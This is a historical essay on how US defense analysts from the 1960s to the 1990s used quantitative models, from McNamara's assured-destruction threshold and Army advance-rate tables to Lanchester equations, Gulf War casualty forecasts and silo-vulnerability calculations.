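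The office set its threshold for deterrence at destroying 20 to 25 percent of the population and 50 percent of industry, which would take about 200 delivered warheads. Enthoven and Smith acknowledged that the threshold was the Secretary's judgment, which the President and Congress had accepted. The population figure had been 30 percent in December 1963, and in 1965 McNamara told President Johnson that the government "cannot and need not state with precision" how much destruction would deter an attack.

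A flattening curve does not show where to stop buying, either. Smith made this point in *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Bundy, November 22* (1963), using the Pentagon's own figures for a war in which the United States struck first. Going from 950 to 1,400 Minuteman missiles would cost another $2.7 billion and save about 45 million American and West European lives, or roughly $60 per life. An analyst who weighs extra benefits against extra costs should keep buying at that price, however flat the curve. Smith was not asking for 1,400 missiles and thought it might be absurd to value lives this way. His example shows that the office also needed a threshold for when to stop, and setting it was a political judgment.

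The threshold was useful for holding down the budget. Once the force passed it, a service had to justify any further weapon by how much it would limit damage to the United States, and the Soviets could usually cancel that benefit for less than the weapon cost. In the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), the services asked for $50.5 billion over five years and McNamara recommended $27.3 billion. He turned down a $12.7 billion missile defense and full-scale development of a new bomber.

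Counterforce, the strategy of attacking the enemy's nuclear weapons, had no such ceiling, because every new Soviet missile became another target. Ted Greenwood and Michael Nacht wrote that the services used counterforce to generate very large requirements in the early 1960s. Their article appears in *Counterforce Strategy*, which Muskie (1974) placed in the Congressional Record. They thought this use was "undoubtedly an important consideration" when McNamara dropped the language of counterforce. If they were right, McNamara adopted assured destruction partly for its effect on the budget.

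The criterion McNamara's staff used to size the nuclear force did not describe how the United States would use the weapons. Greenwood and Nacht wrote that the staff carefully separated this criterion from the plan for fighting a war. Cities made up only 200 of the 1,350 to 2,200 aim points on the 1961 planning list. A history of the war plan, obtained from the National Security Archive, records an early complaint about the plan's "essentially counterforce character". A December 1964 memorandum from McNamara's department, also at the National Security Archive, counted only part of the ICBMs, submarine missiles and bombers toward assured destruction. It assigned the rest to limiting damage, partly by attacking Soviet weapons at their bases. The public statements about destroying cities would have given citizens a poor idea of where most of the warheads were going.

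### One force, three arguments

The best evidence on whether the numbers or the arguments came first is a note by Carl Kaysen, a White House official, from October 1963. In the note, which the Office of the Historian has published, Kaysen compared three years of McNamara's proposals. (The total for 1961 is 100 higher than in the September draft.)

| Year of proposal | Main argument | US missiles planned | Soviet targets expected |
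|---|---|---|---|
| 1961, for 1967 | Controlled attack on Soviet forces | 1,987 | 1,775 |
| 1962, for 1968 | Limiting damage to the United States | 2,163 | 1,510 |
| 1963, for 1969 | Assured destruction | 1,972 | 1,540 |

The argument for the missile force changed every year, but the planned number of missiles varied by no more than about 10 percent. Attacking Soviet forces should take more missiles than destroying cities, so the planned force should have shrunk as the argument shifted from forces to cities. Kaysen suggested that McNamara might regard the numbers as "the minimum the Services will accept". He also predicted that Enthoven would answer the criticism by changing the rationale for the figures but not the figures themselves.

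Kaysen's explanation was a guess, and there are others. Canceling missiles already on order is disruptive, and a force bought for one purpose can serve another. The Air Force had 600 Minuteman missiles on order in November 1961, before most of this argument took place. But Kaysen had also found that the 1963 argument could not support McNamara's 1963 figure of 1,200 Minuteman missiles. He thought that "small changes of emphasis" would justify 950. Under expected conditions, the extra 250 would raise Soviet deaths from 68 to 71 percent of the population.

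They mattered more in the pessimistic case, which combined six unfavorable assumptions, such as a larger Soviet force and less reliable American missiles. Kaysen gave each assumption a one-in-two chance, which was generous, and multiplied to get one chance in 64 that all six would hold. This calculation treats the six as independent. If one mistaken belief about Soviet technology lay behind several of them, the true chance would be higher. Still, McNamara had already hedged against a larger threat. Enthoven recalled that the department built an extra Minuteman factory that it expected never to use, because the factory cost much less than the missiles would have.

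Kermit Gordon, the Budget Director, made a similar case to President Johnson that December. Gordon (1963), in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, reproduced McNamara's latest table for 1969:

| Minuteman missiles | Expected: population killed | Expected: industry destroyed | Pessimistic: population killed | Pessimistic: industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 57% | 17% | 30% |
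| 950 | 69% | 82% | 29% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 87% | 30% | 51% |
| 1,200 | 71% | 89% | 32% | 53% |
| 1,400 | 72% | 90% | 33% | 54% |

The threshold was then 30 percent of the population and 50 percent of industry. Bombers and submarines met it without any Minuteman missiles under expected conditions, while 1,000 Minuteman missiles only just met it under pessimistic ones.

In the August version of the calculation, which Kaysen saw, 1,200 was the smallest force listed that killed 30 percent and destroyed half of industry under pessimistic assumptions. In the November version, 1,000 was enough, but McNamara still recommended 1,200. The calculation was therefore probably not his reason for keeping that number.

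The officials were fairly open about the reasons for not slowing the buildup. Gordon listed the arguments against a slower pace: uncertainty about the Soviets, the other Chiefs' agreement to a figure well below the Air Force's, and the difficulty of persuading Congress and the public. Kaysen let the matter drop because a cut would save little immediately and would give "Goldwaterism" a target, a reference to Republican Senator Barry Goldwater, who wanted a stronger nuclear force.

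The number eventually fell to 1,000 in McNamara's tentative plans for 1964. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, Rusk noted that the Pentagon had found a cut of 200 missiles acceptable in its analysis of assured destruction. The calculations had pointed to a force of 1,000 since late 1963. They may have helped McNamara argue successfully for the smaller force once that was politically possible.

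Even 1,000 was more than the criterion required. The Pentagon synopsis *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* records that McNamara thought the forces "far more than adequate" for assured destruction. In a later budget proposal, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he wrote that the surviving bombers alone could carry the entire payload that assured destruction required. The decision to have bombers, land-based missiles and submarines at the same time predated the office, and the Congressional Research Service (1981) attributed it more to service politics than to strategic requirements.

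The analysts could argue strongly against 2,300 Minuteman missiles, but they had only a weak case for choosing 1,200. Their analysis set an upper limit on the force, and negotiation with the services and Congress seems to have determined how far below that limit it could go.

### The services answer with numbers

Enthoven remembered the Air Force fighting back mainly with political power, through its friends in Congress. It also learned to argue in McNamara's terms. *Air Force Proposed Changes to the Tentative Force Guidance*, a 1964 document in the National Security Archive, defended 1,200 Minuteman missiles with the service's own calculations.

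Some missiles fail before launch, so the Air Force proposed to assign only six targets to every ten missiles, or 1.67 missiles per target. It counted about 600 known targets it would need to hit quickly, such as missile sites and bomber bases, and hitting them required 1,000 missiles. Adding 60 to 80 targets for "unknowns" raised the requirement to about 1,100 missiles. A military intelligence forecast for 1970 implied about 900 targets and 1,500 missiles, and a separate study's estimates ranged from 1,200 to nearly 1,800 missiles. The Air Force then asked for 1,200, partly to keep the cost down.

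This was a better argument than an appeal to military experience because most of its assumptions were visible. McNamara's staff could ask why each group of ten should cover six targets and not seven, or whether the extra 60 to 80 targets existed. But it was still advocacy. The method would have supported any number from 1,000 to 1,800, and the request matched the goal that McNamara had just abandoned.

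The Joint Chiefs' new chairman also adopted the analysts' language and posed their kind of question. In 1961 McNamara had refused the Air Force 160 extra tanker aircraft, on the grounds that Skybolt, a missile launched from bombers, would do more to get the bombers past Soviet defenses. A year later he wanted to cancel Skybolt, which had run into technical trouble. Taylor (1962), in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Taylor)*, disagreed and wrote that the basic question was how much the country should pay to extend the useful life of the B-52 bomber.

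Analysts also competed inside McNamara's own office. Kent, then a brigadier general, worked for Harold Brown, the Pentagon's research director, whose staff became rivals of Enthoven's Systems Analysis office. Brown had Kent do an analysis for McNamara comparing every kind of program for limiting damage from a nuclear attack, from offensive weapons to civil defense.

When GAO examined the rival models of a war in Europe, it found that the competition had not given officials a common basis for comparison. The services had learned to produce analysis, but nobody had required them to produce it in a form the other services could check.

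### Counting Soviet divisions

The office began its work on a war in Europe with a weaker rationale than it had for nuclear forces. In the November 1961 review, the White House staff praised McNamara's "impressively logical" case for the nuclear forces and found nothing comparable for conventional ones. McNamara agreed that the Pentagon had no such rationale yet, although it was planning to spend $20 billion on general purpose forces in 1967, about five times as much as on strategic offensive forces.

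The analysts replaced the old count of 160 to 175 Soviet divisions with a count of soldiers, tanks and guns. The American Heritage interviewer summarized their finding as rough parity between NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, and Enthoven did not dispute the summary. Enthoven explained that military staffs were used to counting units and that many people thought it safest to overestimate an enemy.

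In this case the worst-case estimate discouraged spending, because more troops and tanks seemed pointless if NATO was hopelessly outnumbered. If the two sides were roughly equal, a fairly modest increase might let NATO hold without using nuclear weapons early. Enthoven thought many people preferred the myth of hopeless inferiority because it spared them from closing bases and canceling ineffective programs.

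The analysts' recount supported a course their superiors had already chosen. By September 1961 the administration's NATO policy called for preparing to meet a non-nuclear attack, as LeMay's memorandum acknowledged. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, and counting tanks is plainly better than treating unequal divisions as equal. But parity in soldiers and tanks doesn't account for how well each army would fight or how fast reinforcements would arrive, which no count could determine.

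The finding was slow to change policy. Rusk warned McNamara that the European allies were firm in their position and that moving them toward a major conventional defense would take persistence and patience. In comments in RAND's *Critique of a Brookings Agenda for the Nation on Military Strategy* (1968), Albert Wohlstetter still described the objectives of the general purpose forces as largely unanalyzed, and thought those forces were the best place to look for savings. Two years later, NATO staff working on possible troop reductions conceded that they had previously been unable to rely confidently on their figures for either side's strength (NATO, 1970).

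## How did combat models turn judgment into data?

Even with better counts of Soviet soldiers and tanks, the Pentagon still had to guess how a war in Europe would go. Its analysts tried to find out with combat models, sets of equations that calculate the course of a battle or campaign. A typical model divided the front in Germany into sectors and calculated, for each day of the simulated war, what each side lost in every sector and how far the front line moved.

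GAO reported that one run of IDAGAM, a combat model that the Joint Chiefs' staff used, took 40,000 input numbers, and that a comparable run of VECTOR, a more detailed model, took 212,250. Some of the inputs came from weapons tests. Others, such as the speed at which an army advances against resistance, were matters of judgment, and a guess in a database looks the same as a measurement. One specialist whom GAO quoted said that plenty of "very subjective analysts" were willing to provide a "guesstimate".

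### From 52 battles to 840 numbers

The best-documented example is a set of tables showing how fast ground forces advance. The Research Analysis Corporation, an Army contractor, wrote a history of the tables in 1972, and GAO later reprinted it.

The tables began with two papers that Army officers published in 1954. Colonel A. D. Hulse studied 20 advances by American armored forces in Italy and northwest Europe during World War II. Lieutenant Colonel N. W. Parsons studied 32 attacks by infantry battalions, mostly in Western Europe, with seven in Italy and three on Guadalcanal. Parsons could use only attacks whose records included a start time, a finish time and a map. The slowest attack moved 13.4 yards an hour and the fastest 1,760.

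Both papers covered only successful attacks. Parsons noted that the same units had often failed over similar ground against similar resistance, but left those attacks out. Hulse warned that the German air force had hardly interfered with the American advances, while Allied bombing had reduced German mobility to perhaps 30 percent of normal.

From these cases the two officers proposed ranges of speed for five types of terrain and five degrees of enemy resistance. Hulse's table carried the label "for use in map maneuvers". These are some of Parsons's figures for infantry battalions, in yards per hour:

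| Terrain | Light resistance (5 to 1 or more) | Moderate (4 to 1) | Heavy (3 to 1) | Very heavy (2 to 1 or less) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 800–1,200 | 500–800 | 400–600 | 300–500 |
| Moderately close | 500–900 | 200–500 | 150–350 | 100–300 |
| Mountainous | 300–500 | 200–300 | 150–250 | 100–200 |

The degree of resistance was a judgment about how hard the defenders had fought. The ratio of attackers to defenders, given in parentheses, was only a "rough and approximate" guide to the degree of resistance.

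In 1957 the Continental Army Command reprinted the tables in a war-gaming handbook and credited the two papers. But the handbook's editors made the force ratio the column heading and put the degree of resistance in parentheses. Users then only had to count the troops instead of judging how hard the defenders would fight, as the original table required. The count is a poor substitute for that judgment because outnumbered defenders sometimes hold out and sometimes run.

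The editors also converted Hulse's miles per day into yards per hour by assuming 14 hours of attack per day. But one of Hulse's two-day battles involved 11 hours of attack and another involved 28. A force that covers 14 miles in two days averages half a mile an hour if it attacks for 28 hours, but almost 1.3 miles an hour if it attacks for 11.

A second handbook, in 1958, dropped the daily rates and kept the hourly ones, without mentioning the 14-hour day. It also replaced "battalions and combat commands" with "units", so readers could no longer tell what size of force the figures described. It kept only three types of terrain, so its tables contained 30 ranges.

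The Army War College's manual of 1959–60 cited no source for its tables. It separated resistance from the force ratio and redefined it as six defensive postures, from a fortified zone to a disorganized retreat. With ten force ratios and six types of terrain, for both infantry and armor, this made 720 combinations. The writers matched the limits of the new tables to those of the old ones and mostly interpolated linearly between them. Each entry was now a single speed instead of a range. The 720 figures looked much more precise than the 30 ranges, but they contained no new observations.

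In 1963 the Research Analysis Corporation turned the War College's hourly speeds for battalions into daily speeds for divisions, which are many times larger. Its manual assumed the figures already applied to divisions, because the College had not specified the size of the force. It converted hours into days using Korean War data on how long troops moved in a day. Those data survived only in the unpublished notes of one of the author's colleagues, and later critics pointed out that they covered just two campaigns.

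The author then multiplied each speed by an estimated probability that the attack would succeed. Some correction was needed, because Hulse and Parsons had left out failed attacks. But the tables now gave an average advance for each situation, and users could not separate the speed from the assumed chance of success.

By 1969 programmers had turned this manual game into a computer model, ATLAS, which the Army had made part of its force-planning system. Some later versions of the tables had up to 840 rates, many of them zero. GAO concluded that the current rates had "little, if any, traceable connection with historical fact". A reviewer in 1973 had called the original papers rough and hasty, and thought later users had taken them far beyond what Hulse and Parsons intended.

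The errors mattered because planners used the speed of an advance to work out how much time NATO would have to bring in reserves and which airfields it would still hold. The advance rates used by NATO countries differed by factors of three to five, and so did those used by organizations within a single country. If NATO would lose an airfield in ten days at one rate, it might lose it in two or three at another.

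The Army eventually went back to the historical records. In *A Compilation of Data on Rates of Advance in Land Combat Operations*, published 36 years after the first two papers, Helmbold (1990) set out to assemble as much of the existing statistical evidence as possible. But modelers have continued to predict speed from force ratios. *Advance Rates in Combat* (2023), from the Dupuy Institute, a research group that studies historical battles, notes that they have often done so even though there is no direct relationship between the two.

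### Lanchester's equations

The models also had to calculate losses, and many used equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1914. His linear law applies when soldiers fire into an area without seeing their targets, and it makes a side's strength proportional to its numbers. His square law applies when soldiers aim at visible targets and switch to the survivors after each kill, and it makes strength proportional to the square of the numbers.

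GAO illustrated the difference with an example in which 20 NATO tanks fight 60 Warsaw Pact tanks until one side has none left. B is the number of NATO tanks, R is the number of Pact tanks, and e is the effectiveness of one NATO tank relative to one Pact tank.

Under the linear law, R − eB stays constant during the battle. If the tanks are equally good, e is 1 and R − eB is 60 − 20 = 40, so 40 Pact tanks remain when the last NATO tank is gone. The two sides would destroy each other completely only if a NATO tank were three times as effective as a Pact tank.

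Under the square law, each side loses tanks at a rate proportional to the number of enemy tanks firing at it. Pact losses are proportional to eB, and NATO losses to R. Dividing one rate by the other and integrating shows that R² − eB² stays constant. If the tanks are equally effective, this is 3,600 − 400 = 3,200, and the Pact finishes with the square root of 3,200, or about 57 tanks. NATO's tanks would now have to be nine times as effective to break even, because the Pact has three times as many tanks firing and NATO has a third as many to absorb the fire.

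The choice of law can therefore settle an argument about what to buy. Suppose a new tank costs three times as much as the old one and is three times as effective. Under the linear law, 20 new tanks would fight 60 old ones, which cost the same in total, to a draw. Under the square law, the new tanks would lose and 49 of the old tanks would survive. An Army that wants the new tank can make a better case with the linear law than with the square law, which favors critics who want more of the old ones.

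The Pentagon's models used different laws for missiles shooting at attacking aircraft. The Army's model, CEM, used the linear law, while the LULEJIAN model in the Secretary's office used an approximation of the square law. GAO asked which was correct and answered, "we do not know." F. B. Kapper, the former adviser to the Joint Chiefs' organization, thought that officials often used model studies to make up for NATO's smaller numbers, and warned that they could not do so for long without severe consequences.

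The best-known evidence for Lanchester's theory came from Iwo Jima, which American forces captured from the Japanese in 1945. In 1954 J. H. Engel compared the theory's predictions with the number of troops who survived as the battle went on, and the two matched closely for more than a month. But Iwo Jima was an unusually simple battle, because the Japanese defenders could neither retreat nor bring in reinforcements. That made it much closer to Lanchester's duel than a war across Germany would have been. Engel cautioned against concluding that his work validated the theory, and GAO reported that many other studies contradicted his result.

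The Dupuy Institute lists nine later tests of Lanchester's laws since 1975, several on the battles of Kursk and the Ardennes, and says none could establish the square law or really establish the linear one. The institute has its own combat model to promote and supplied the data for all nine tests, but it reports that outsiders carried out eight of them independently. Lanchester had warned that special conditions on land could suspend or mask the square law.

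Modelers who did not rely on Lanchester had other problems. IDAGAM's loss rates came from curves that analysts had drawn from 37 engagements in World War II and Korea. Fifteen of these took place on Okinawa and only two in France, yet the model was for a war in Germany. CEM's losses depended mainly on a number its users called the k-factor. They found it by running the equations backward until the model matched the result of a war game, a field experiment or another model. GAO could find no record of the values they used or the scenarios behind them. If the k-factor came from a war game, CEM was calculating losses with a constant based on referees' judgments about a different imaginary battle.

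### Who gives up first, and what counts as success

Armies seldom fight until they are destroyed, so modelers usually set a casualty breakpoint, the percentage of losses at which each side stops fighting. IDAGAM's curves show how easily a breakpoint can reverse a result. When attackers outnumber a prepared defense by three to one, they lose 1.3 percent of their troops a day and the defenders lose 2.1 percent. If these rates stay the same and both sides give up after losing 20 percent, the defenders reach that point in nine and a half days and the attackers in about 15, so the attack succeeds. If only the attackers' breakpoint changes, to 12 percent, they give up a few hours before the defenders would have, and the attack fails.

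The evidence against breakpoints was as old as the advance tables. In 1954 D. K. Clark, at the Johns Hopkins University office whose field group published Hulse and Parsons, studied casualties in infantry battalions and concluded that combat data did not support the idea that a unit stops being effective at a specific percentage of losses. In 1980 GAO found that modelers were still using breakpoints, probably because a computer needs some rule for ending a battle and nobody had a better one.

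Changing the measure of effectiveness, the quantity a study uses to rank alternatives, can reverse the study's conclusion even when every number is right. Early in World War II, German and Italian aircraft were seriously damaging British merchant ships in the Mediterranean, so the British put antiaircraft guns on some of the ships. The guns were expensive and needed elsewhere, and their crews had little training. Reports showed that the guns shot down only about 4 percent of the attacking planes, so they looked like a waste.

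The purpose of the guns, though, was to protect the ships, so the analysts were right to measure how many ships sank. Of the ships attacked, 25 percent of those without guns sank, compared with 10 percent of those with them. The likely explanation is that gunfire spoiled the pilots' aim even when it missed the planes. This was not a controlled experiment, however, and the armed ships may also have been faster or better escorted.

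GAO suspected that studies of close air support, in which aircraft attack enemy troops near the front line, had the same fault. Many ranked aircraft by the number of targets they destroyed. But if their main value is to scatter and delay the enemy, the best design could be quite different. GAO found little research on the question and could not itself identify a good measure.

### The "base of sand"

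The people who built the models knew about many of these weaknesses. In September 1977 the Office of Naval Research brought government officials, contractors and academics together to discuss models of large-scale war. Low (1981) wrote in *Theater-Level Gaming and Analysis Workshop for Force Planning* that the most crucial problem was the lack of any theory connecting combat models with real war.

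Hardly any senior decisionmakers attended. Low thought they would have been "severely disturbed" by the shaky state of the field, and suggested inviting them, but perhaps only "after we tidy up our affairs a bit". The embarrassment is understandable, but the officials who relied on the results had the greatest need to know how weak those results were, and they would have heard about the problem only after the specialists had fixed it.

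More than a decade later, the problem remained. In December 1989, a small group of senior scientists and analysts, all of whom had built and used military models, met at RAND for several days. In the resulting paper, *The Base of Sand Problem*, Davis and Blumenthal wrote that the Defense Department did not realize how many of its models stood on a "base of sand". Modelers seldom verified their work, and often nobody was sure what a model assumed. The department was spending heavily on better computers and linking models together, but showed far too little interest in whether the lessons drawn from the models were valid. It was also about to rely more on simulations, which would replace many field exercises.

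Davis and Blumenthal blamed the lack of a serious science of combat and of a national office responsible for creating one. They proposed an Office of Military Science that would pay for historical research, compare rival models and publish the disagreements. They did not want it to certify models, because a model can suit one study and not another, and they thought central certification would lead to "bureaucratic mischief". They also wrote that there were "no villains" in their story. They had good reason to be polite to colleagues and sponsors, but their diagnosis fits the history of the advance tables well.

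### The Gulf War forecasts

While Davis and Blumenthal were updating their paper in February 1991, the United States was fighting Iraq. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, officials and outside experts had tried to predict the casualties in a war to drive the Iraqis out. The Dupuy Institute later collected many of the forecasts, and the Seattle Times asked some of the forecasters to explain themselves in *Prophets And Losses* (1991).

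| Forecaster | Method | Predicted American losses |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs and National Security Council, as a magazine reported in September 1990 | Reportedly Defense Department computer models | 20,000–30,000 dead and wounded |
| Barry Posen, November 1990 | Casualty rates from Normandy and two Arab-Israeli wars | 4,000–10,000 dead and wounded, with 1,000 dead in the lower case |
| Joshua Epstein, December 1990 | Epstein's own computer model | 3,344–16,059 dead and wounded, including 1,049–4,136 dead |
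| Central Command medical staff, reportedly in December 1990 | Unknown | 20,000 dead and wounded, including 7,000 dead |
| Trevor Dupuy, December 1990 and later | A model that draws on historical battles | At least 1,300 dead, and up to 15,000 dead and wounded |
| John Mearsheimer, January 1991 | A comparison of the two armies, without a model | Fewer than 1,000 dead |

The ground war lasted about four days. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that 79 Americans and an estimated 61 allied troops died in it. A mid-March count put American losses for the whole war at 125 killed and 357 wounded in action. The Pentagon's reported forecast was therefore at least 40 times too high, and even the low end of Epstein's range was about seven times too high. Mearsheimer, who used no model, came closest, although a forecast as broad as "fewer than 1,000" is easy to get right.

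The comparison is a little unfair to the Pentagon's early figures, which were probably based on a frontal attack on Kuwait with one Army corps and a Marine force. The administration switched to a flanking attack with two Army corps, partly because officials feared heavy casualties. If the forecasts contributed to that decision, they helped prevent the battle they described. But the change of plan does not explain the later errors. In mid-February, long after the switch, the Army's personnel command still expected 20,000 casualties in the first five days.

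Epstein did not think the result discredited the model, because the Iraqis had not resisted: "If war doesn't happen, the model doesn't apply." That fairly describes what the model could do, but it is a weak defense of the forecast, because how hard the Iraqis would fight was a large part of what Congress wanted to know. Parsons and Hulse had at least left the users of their tables to judge resistance for themselves.

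Most of these errors look honest. Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, calculated that the coalition's loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in its 1967 victory, one of the most lopsided on record. Biddle thought the earlier projections were reasonable given what people knew, and attributed the low losses to skilled troops using advanced weapons to exploit Iraqi mistakes. Army planners made the same kind of error without relying on a computer. Anderson, in *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, blames their large overestimates on their use of Army doctrine, and finds that Dupuy's forecasts from historical data were far more accurate.

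The medical and personnel staffs may also have been making worst-case estimates. In January 1991 Senator Edward Kennedy, who opposed going to war, treated the military's preparations as a forecast. He told the Senate that the 45,000 body bags the Pentagon had sent to the region were "all the evidence we need" of the lives a war would take.

One forecaster did admit to advocacy. Edward Luttwak, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, had told the Senate that thousands of Americans would die in a ground invasion. Luttwak said afterward that this had been an attempt to persuade the military to rely on air power, not a real forecast: "you only make forecasts when they are conducive to your advocacy." The Senate had heard him even though he had not used a model.

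### Did anyone steer the models?

There is little evidence that anyone altered the advance tables to get a particular result. The editors worked for different organizations over 15 years, and their changes raised the speeds in some versions and lowered them in others. Hulse and Parsons's top speed was 30 miles a day, while top speeds in later versions ranged from 15 to 62. Somebody who wanted to make the Soviet army look faster, or slower, would have been more consistent. The editors wanted complete tables that were easy to use, and each trusted the previous version.

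ATLAS also contained a mistake that could have looked like bias. Its equations for close air support canceled out, so the aircraft on either side had no effect on the outcome of a battle. That result would suit an Army asking for more ground troops. But the Institute for Defense Analyses, which worked for the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs and had no stake in the Army's budget, missed the same error when it developed its own model from ATLAS in 1971. According to GAO, the error lasted until an appraisal of the models in 1973.

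An advocate still had many ways to influence the models' results. IDAGAM's users could choose among several equations for losses in air combat, and its documentation gave no guidance on which to pick. This made it easy to try several equations and report only the one that gave the preferred result, a practice called specification search. GAO did not accuse anyone of doing this and said it was not criticizing any specific decision.

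The Dupuy Institute's *Do Senior Decisionmakers Understand the Models and Analyses That Guide Their Choices?* includes the clearest account of steering, from John Scales, a retired Army brigadier general. More than 20 years earlier, Scales had worked on studies of what forces the Army needed, using a model that the Field Artillery School ran. In the results, scouts hidden behind enemy lines were useless, and Firefinder radars, which locate enemy guns, were extremely valuable and almost never destroyed.

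Scales looked into the code and found that the programmers had classified the scouts as ordinary infantry, so the scouts fired on any enemy within range and were killed. The programmers had also set the Firefinder radars' vulnerable area to zero, which made them impossible to kill. When Scales complained, the senior analyst replied, "If we let the Firefinders be killed, the model results are uninteresting." Scales took this to mean that without the radars the American side always lost badly, whatever forces or weapons the analysts tried.

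This account is one officer's recollection, decades later. If it is accurate, the way the scouts were modeled was probably an honest mistake, but the analysts knew the radars were unrealistic and kept them that way. They may have done so because they needed a model whose results differed between options, not because they wanted to sell radars. Even so, anyone who used the results to choose between the scouts and the radars would have relied on a zero that the analysts knew was false.

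## How did force-exchange models make the case for new missiles?

The combat models needed so many inputs that outsiders could hardly check them, but a basic force-exchange model of an attack on missile silos needs only five, and anyone with a pocket calculator can repeat the calculation. In the late 1970s this calculation seemed to show that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy most American land-based missiles in a surprise attack. Advocates of new weapons called the dangerous years ahead a "window of vulnerability". As Bunn and Tsipis (1983) wrote in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, the idea became the main justification for a new generation of American weapons, including the MX, a land-based missile with ten warheads.

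The worry came from multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a silo. If its missiles carry one warhead each, it uses two missiles for every one it destroys. If they carry ten, a single missile can attack five silos.

The United States tested MIRVs first and had about 2,200 warheads on its ICBMs by the mid-1970s. Podvig's (2008) study of Soviet missile records, *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, reports that the Soviets deployed their first MIRVed missile in 1974 and were soon adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year.

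### The silo calculation

A silo is an underground concrete structure that protects a missile from blast. A warhead destroys it by exploding within a certain distance, the lethal radius (LR), which depends on the warhead's explosive yield and the silo's strength. The usual measure of accuracy is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle within which half the warheads land. If the misses scatter evenly around the target, the probability that one working warhead destroys the silo is:

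p = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

If the CEP equals the lethal radius, p is 50 percent. If the CEP is half the lethal radius, p is 94 percent.

Some missiles fail, so the analyst multiplies p, the chance that a warhead destroys a silo if its missile works, by the missile's reliability. If two warheads from different missiles attack the same silo, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one destroys it is 1 − (1 − p)², where p now includes reliability.

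Suppose the Soviets send two warheads at each of 1,000 silos, with a reliability of 0.8 and a lethal radius of 0.20 nautical miles. With a CEP of 0.15 nautical miles, a working warhead has a 71 percent chance of destroying its silo. Reliability cuts that to 57 percent. The silo has a 43 percent chance of surviving one warhead and a 19 percent chance of surviving two, which leaves about 188 silos. With a CEP of 0.25 nautical miles, each warhead has a 29 percent chance of destroying its silo after accounting for reliability, and about 509 silos survive.

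The two CEPs differ by about 185 meters after a flight of up to 10,000 kilometers. Both values are realistic for the period. Podvig reports that in 1974 American intelligence estimated the CEP of the new Soviet missiles at about 0.25 nautical miles and thought the next generation might reach 0.15 in the early 1980s.

Accuracy matters much more than explosive power in this formula. Lethal radius grows roughly with the cube root of yield, so halving the CEP has the same effect as making the warhead eight times as powerful.

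Bunn and Tsipis analyzed an attack by the Soviet SS-19, the case that most concerned Washington. Its warheads had an estimated yield of 550 kilotons and a CEP of 250 meters, and would have to explode within about 300 meters of a Minuteman silo to destroy it. With perfect reliability, one warhead had a 63 percent chance of success and two had an 86 percent chance. With a more plausible reliability of 75 percent, two had a 72 percent chance. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were then citing 70 to 75 percent.

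Government analysts also had much larger programs for calculating the results of an entire nuclear war. The Arsenal Exchange Model, one of the best known, sorted weapons and targets into classes. It then used linear programming, a method for finding the best way to divide limited resources, to assign warheads so that they did the most damage. Its users had to enter figures for the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the strength of silos. They also had to decide how much each target was worth, which no test could measure.

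In *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, Leitenberg (1985) surveyed more than 40 published exchange studies and thought federal contractors had produced a larger number of secret ones.

### What the silo count leaves out

The silo calculation assumes that the United States waits for both warheads to arrive before it launches anything. The result changes a great deal if it launches sooner. These are the missiles, out of 1,000, that would survive or get away in the example above:

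| When the United States launches | CEP 0.15 | CEP 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| After both warheads have arrived | 188 | 509 |
| Between the first warhead and the second | 433 | 713 |
| Before the first warhead arrives | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The middle row optimistically assumes that every missile that survives the first warhead can still launch, but a near miss might jam the silo door. Launching before impact has a more serious drawback, because officials would have perhaps half an hour to decide, using satellite and radar evidence that might be wrong. Greenwood and Nacht, whose 1974 article Muskie reprinted, reported the concern that such a policy would make accidental nuclear war more likely. Still, a Soviet planner could not count on the Americans to wait for impact before launching.

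The calculation also leaves out submarines and bombers. According to Bunn and Tsipis, land-based missiles made up only about a quarter of American strategic forces. If that means a quarter of the warheads, an attack that left 188 silos would leave up to 80 percent of all American warheads, and one that left 509 silos would leave up to 88 percent. The real figures would be lower, since the Soviets would also destroy submarines in port and bombers that failed to take off in time. But the difference in surviving forces between the two accuracies, which looks decisive when only silos are counted, becomes fairly small when submarines and bombers are included.

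According to Podvig, American intelligence agencies judged in 1980 that the country's submarines and bombers could destroy "more than 70 percent of the Soviet economic value". By the standard of assured destruction that McNamara's analysts had used, the United States could still retaliate. Anyone who wanted to show that it was in danger needed a different measure.

### Nitze's throw-weight argument

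Paul Nitze presented a force-exchange model in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1976. He had been Deputy Secretary of Defense and had helped negotiate the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreements with the Soviet Union. Later that year he served on Team B, the outside panel that reviewed the CIA's estimates of Soviet strategy.

Nitze argued from throw-weight, the payload a missile can lift to intercontinental range. More throw-weight allows a missile to carry larger warheads or more of them. Soviet missiles were generally much bigger than American ones. Nitze's article included charts by a former assistant, T. K. Jones, that projected a large Soviet lead within a decade. Nitze compared the two sides' forces both before and after an exchange.

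*America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Paul Nitze, sets out the reasoning in a chapter called *The Nitze Scenario*. In the scenario, the Soviets attack American missile silos with a fraction of their force. The president still has submarines and bombers, but these can mainly strike cities, which the Soviets have evacuated. If he strikes them, the Soviets will use their remaining missiles to destroy American cities, so he may give in. Nitze thought such a war very unlikely, but believed that Soviet leaders who saw the same figures would take more risks in a crisis.

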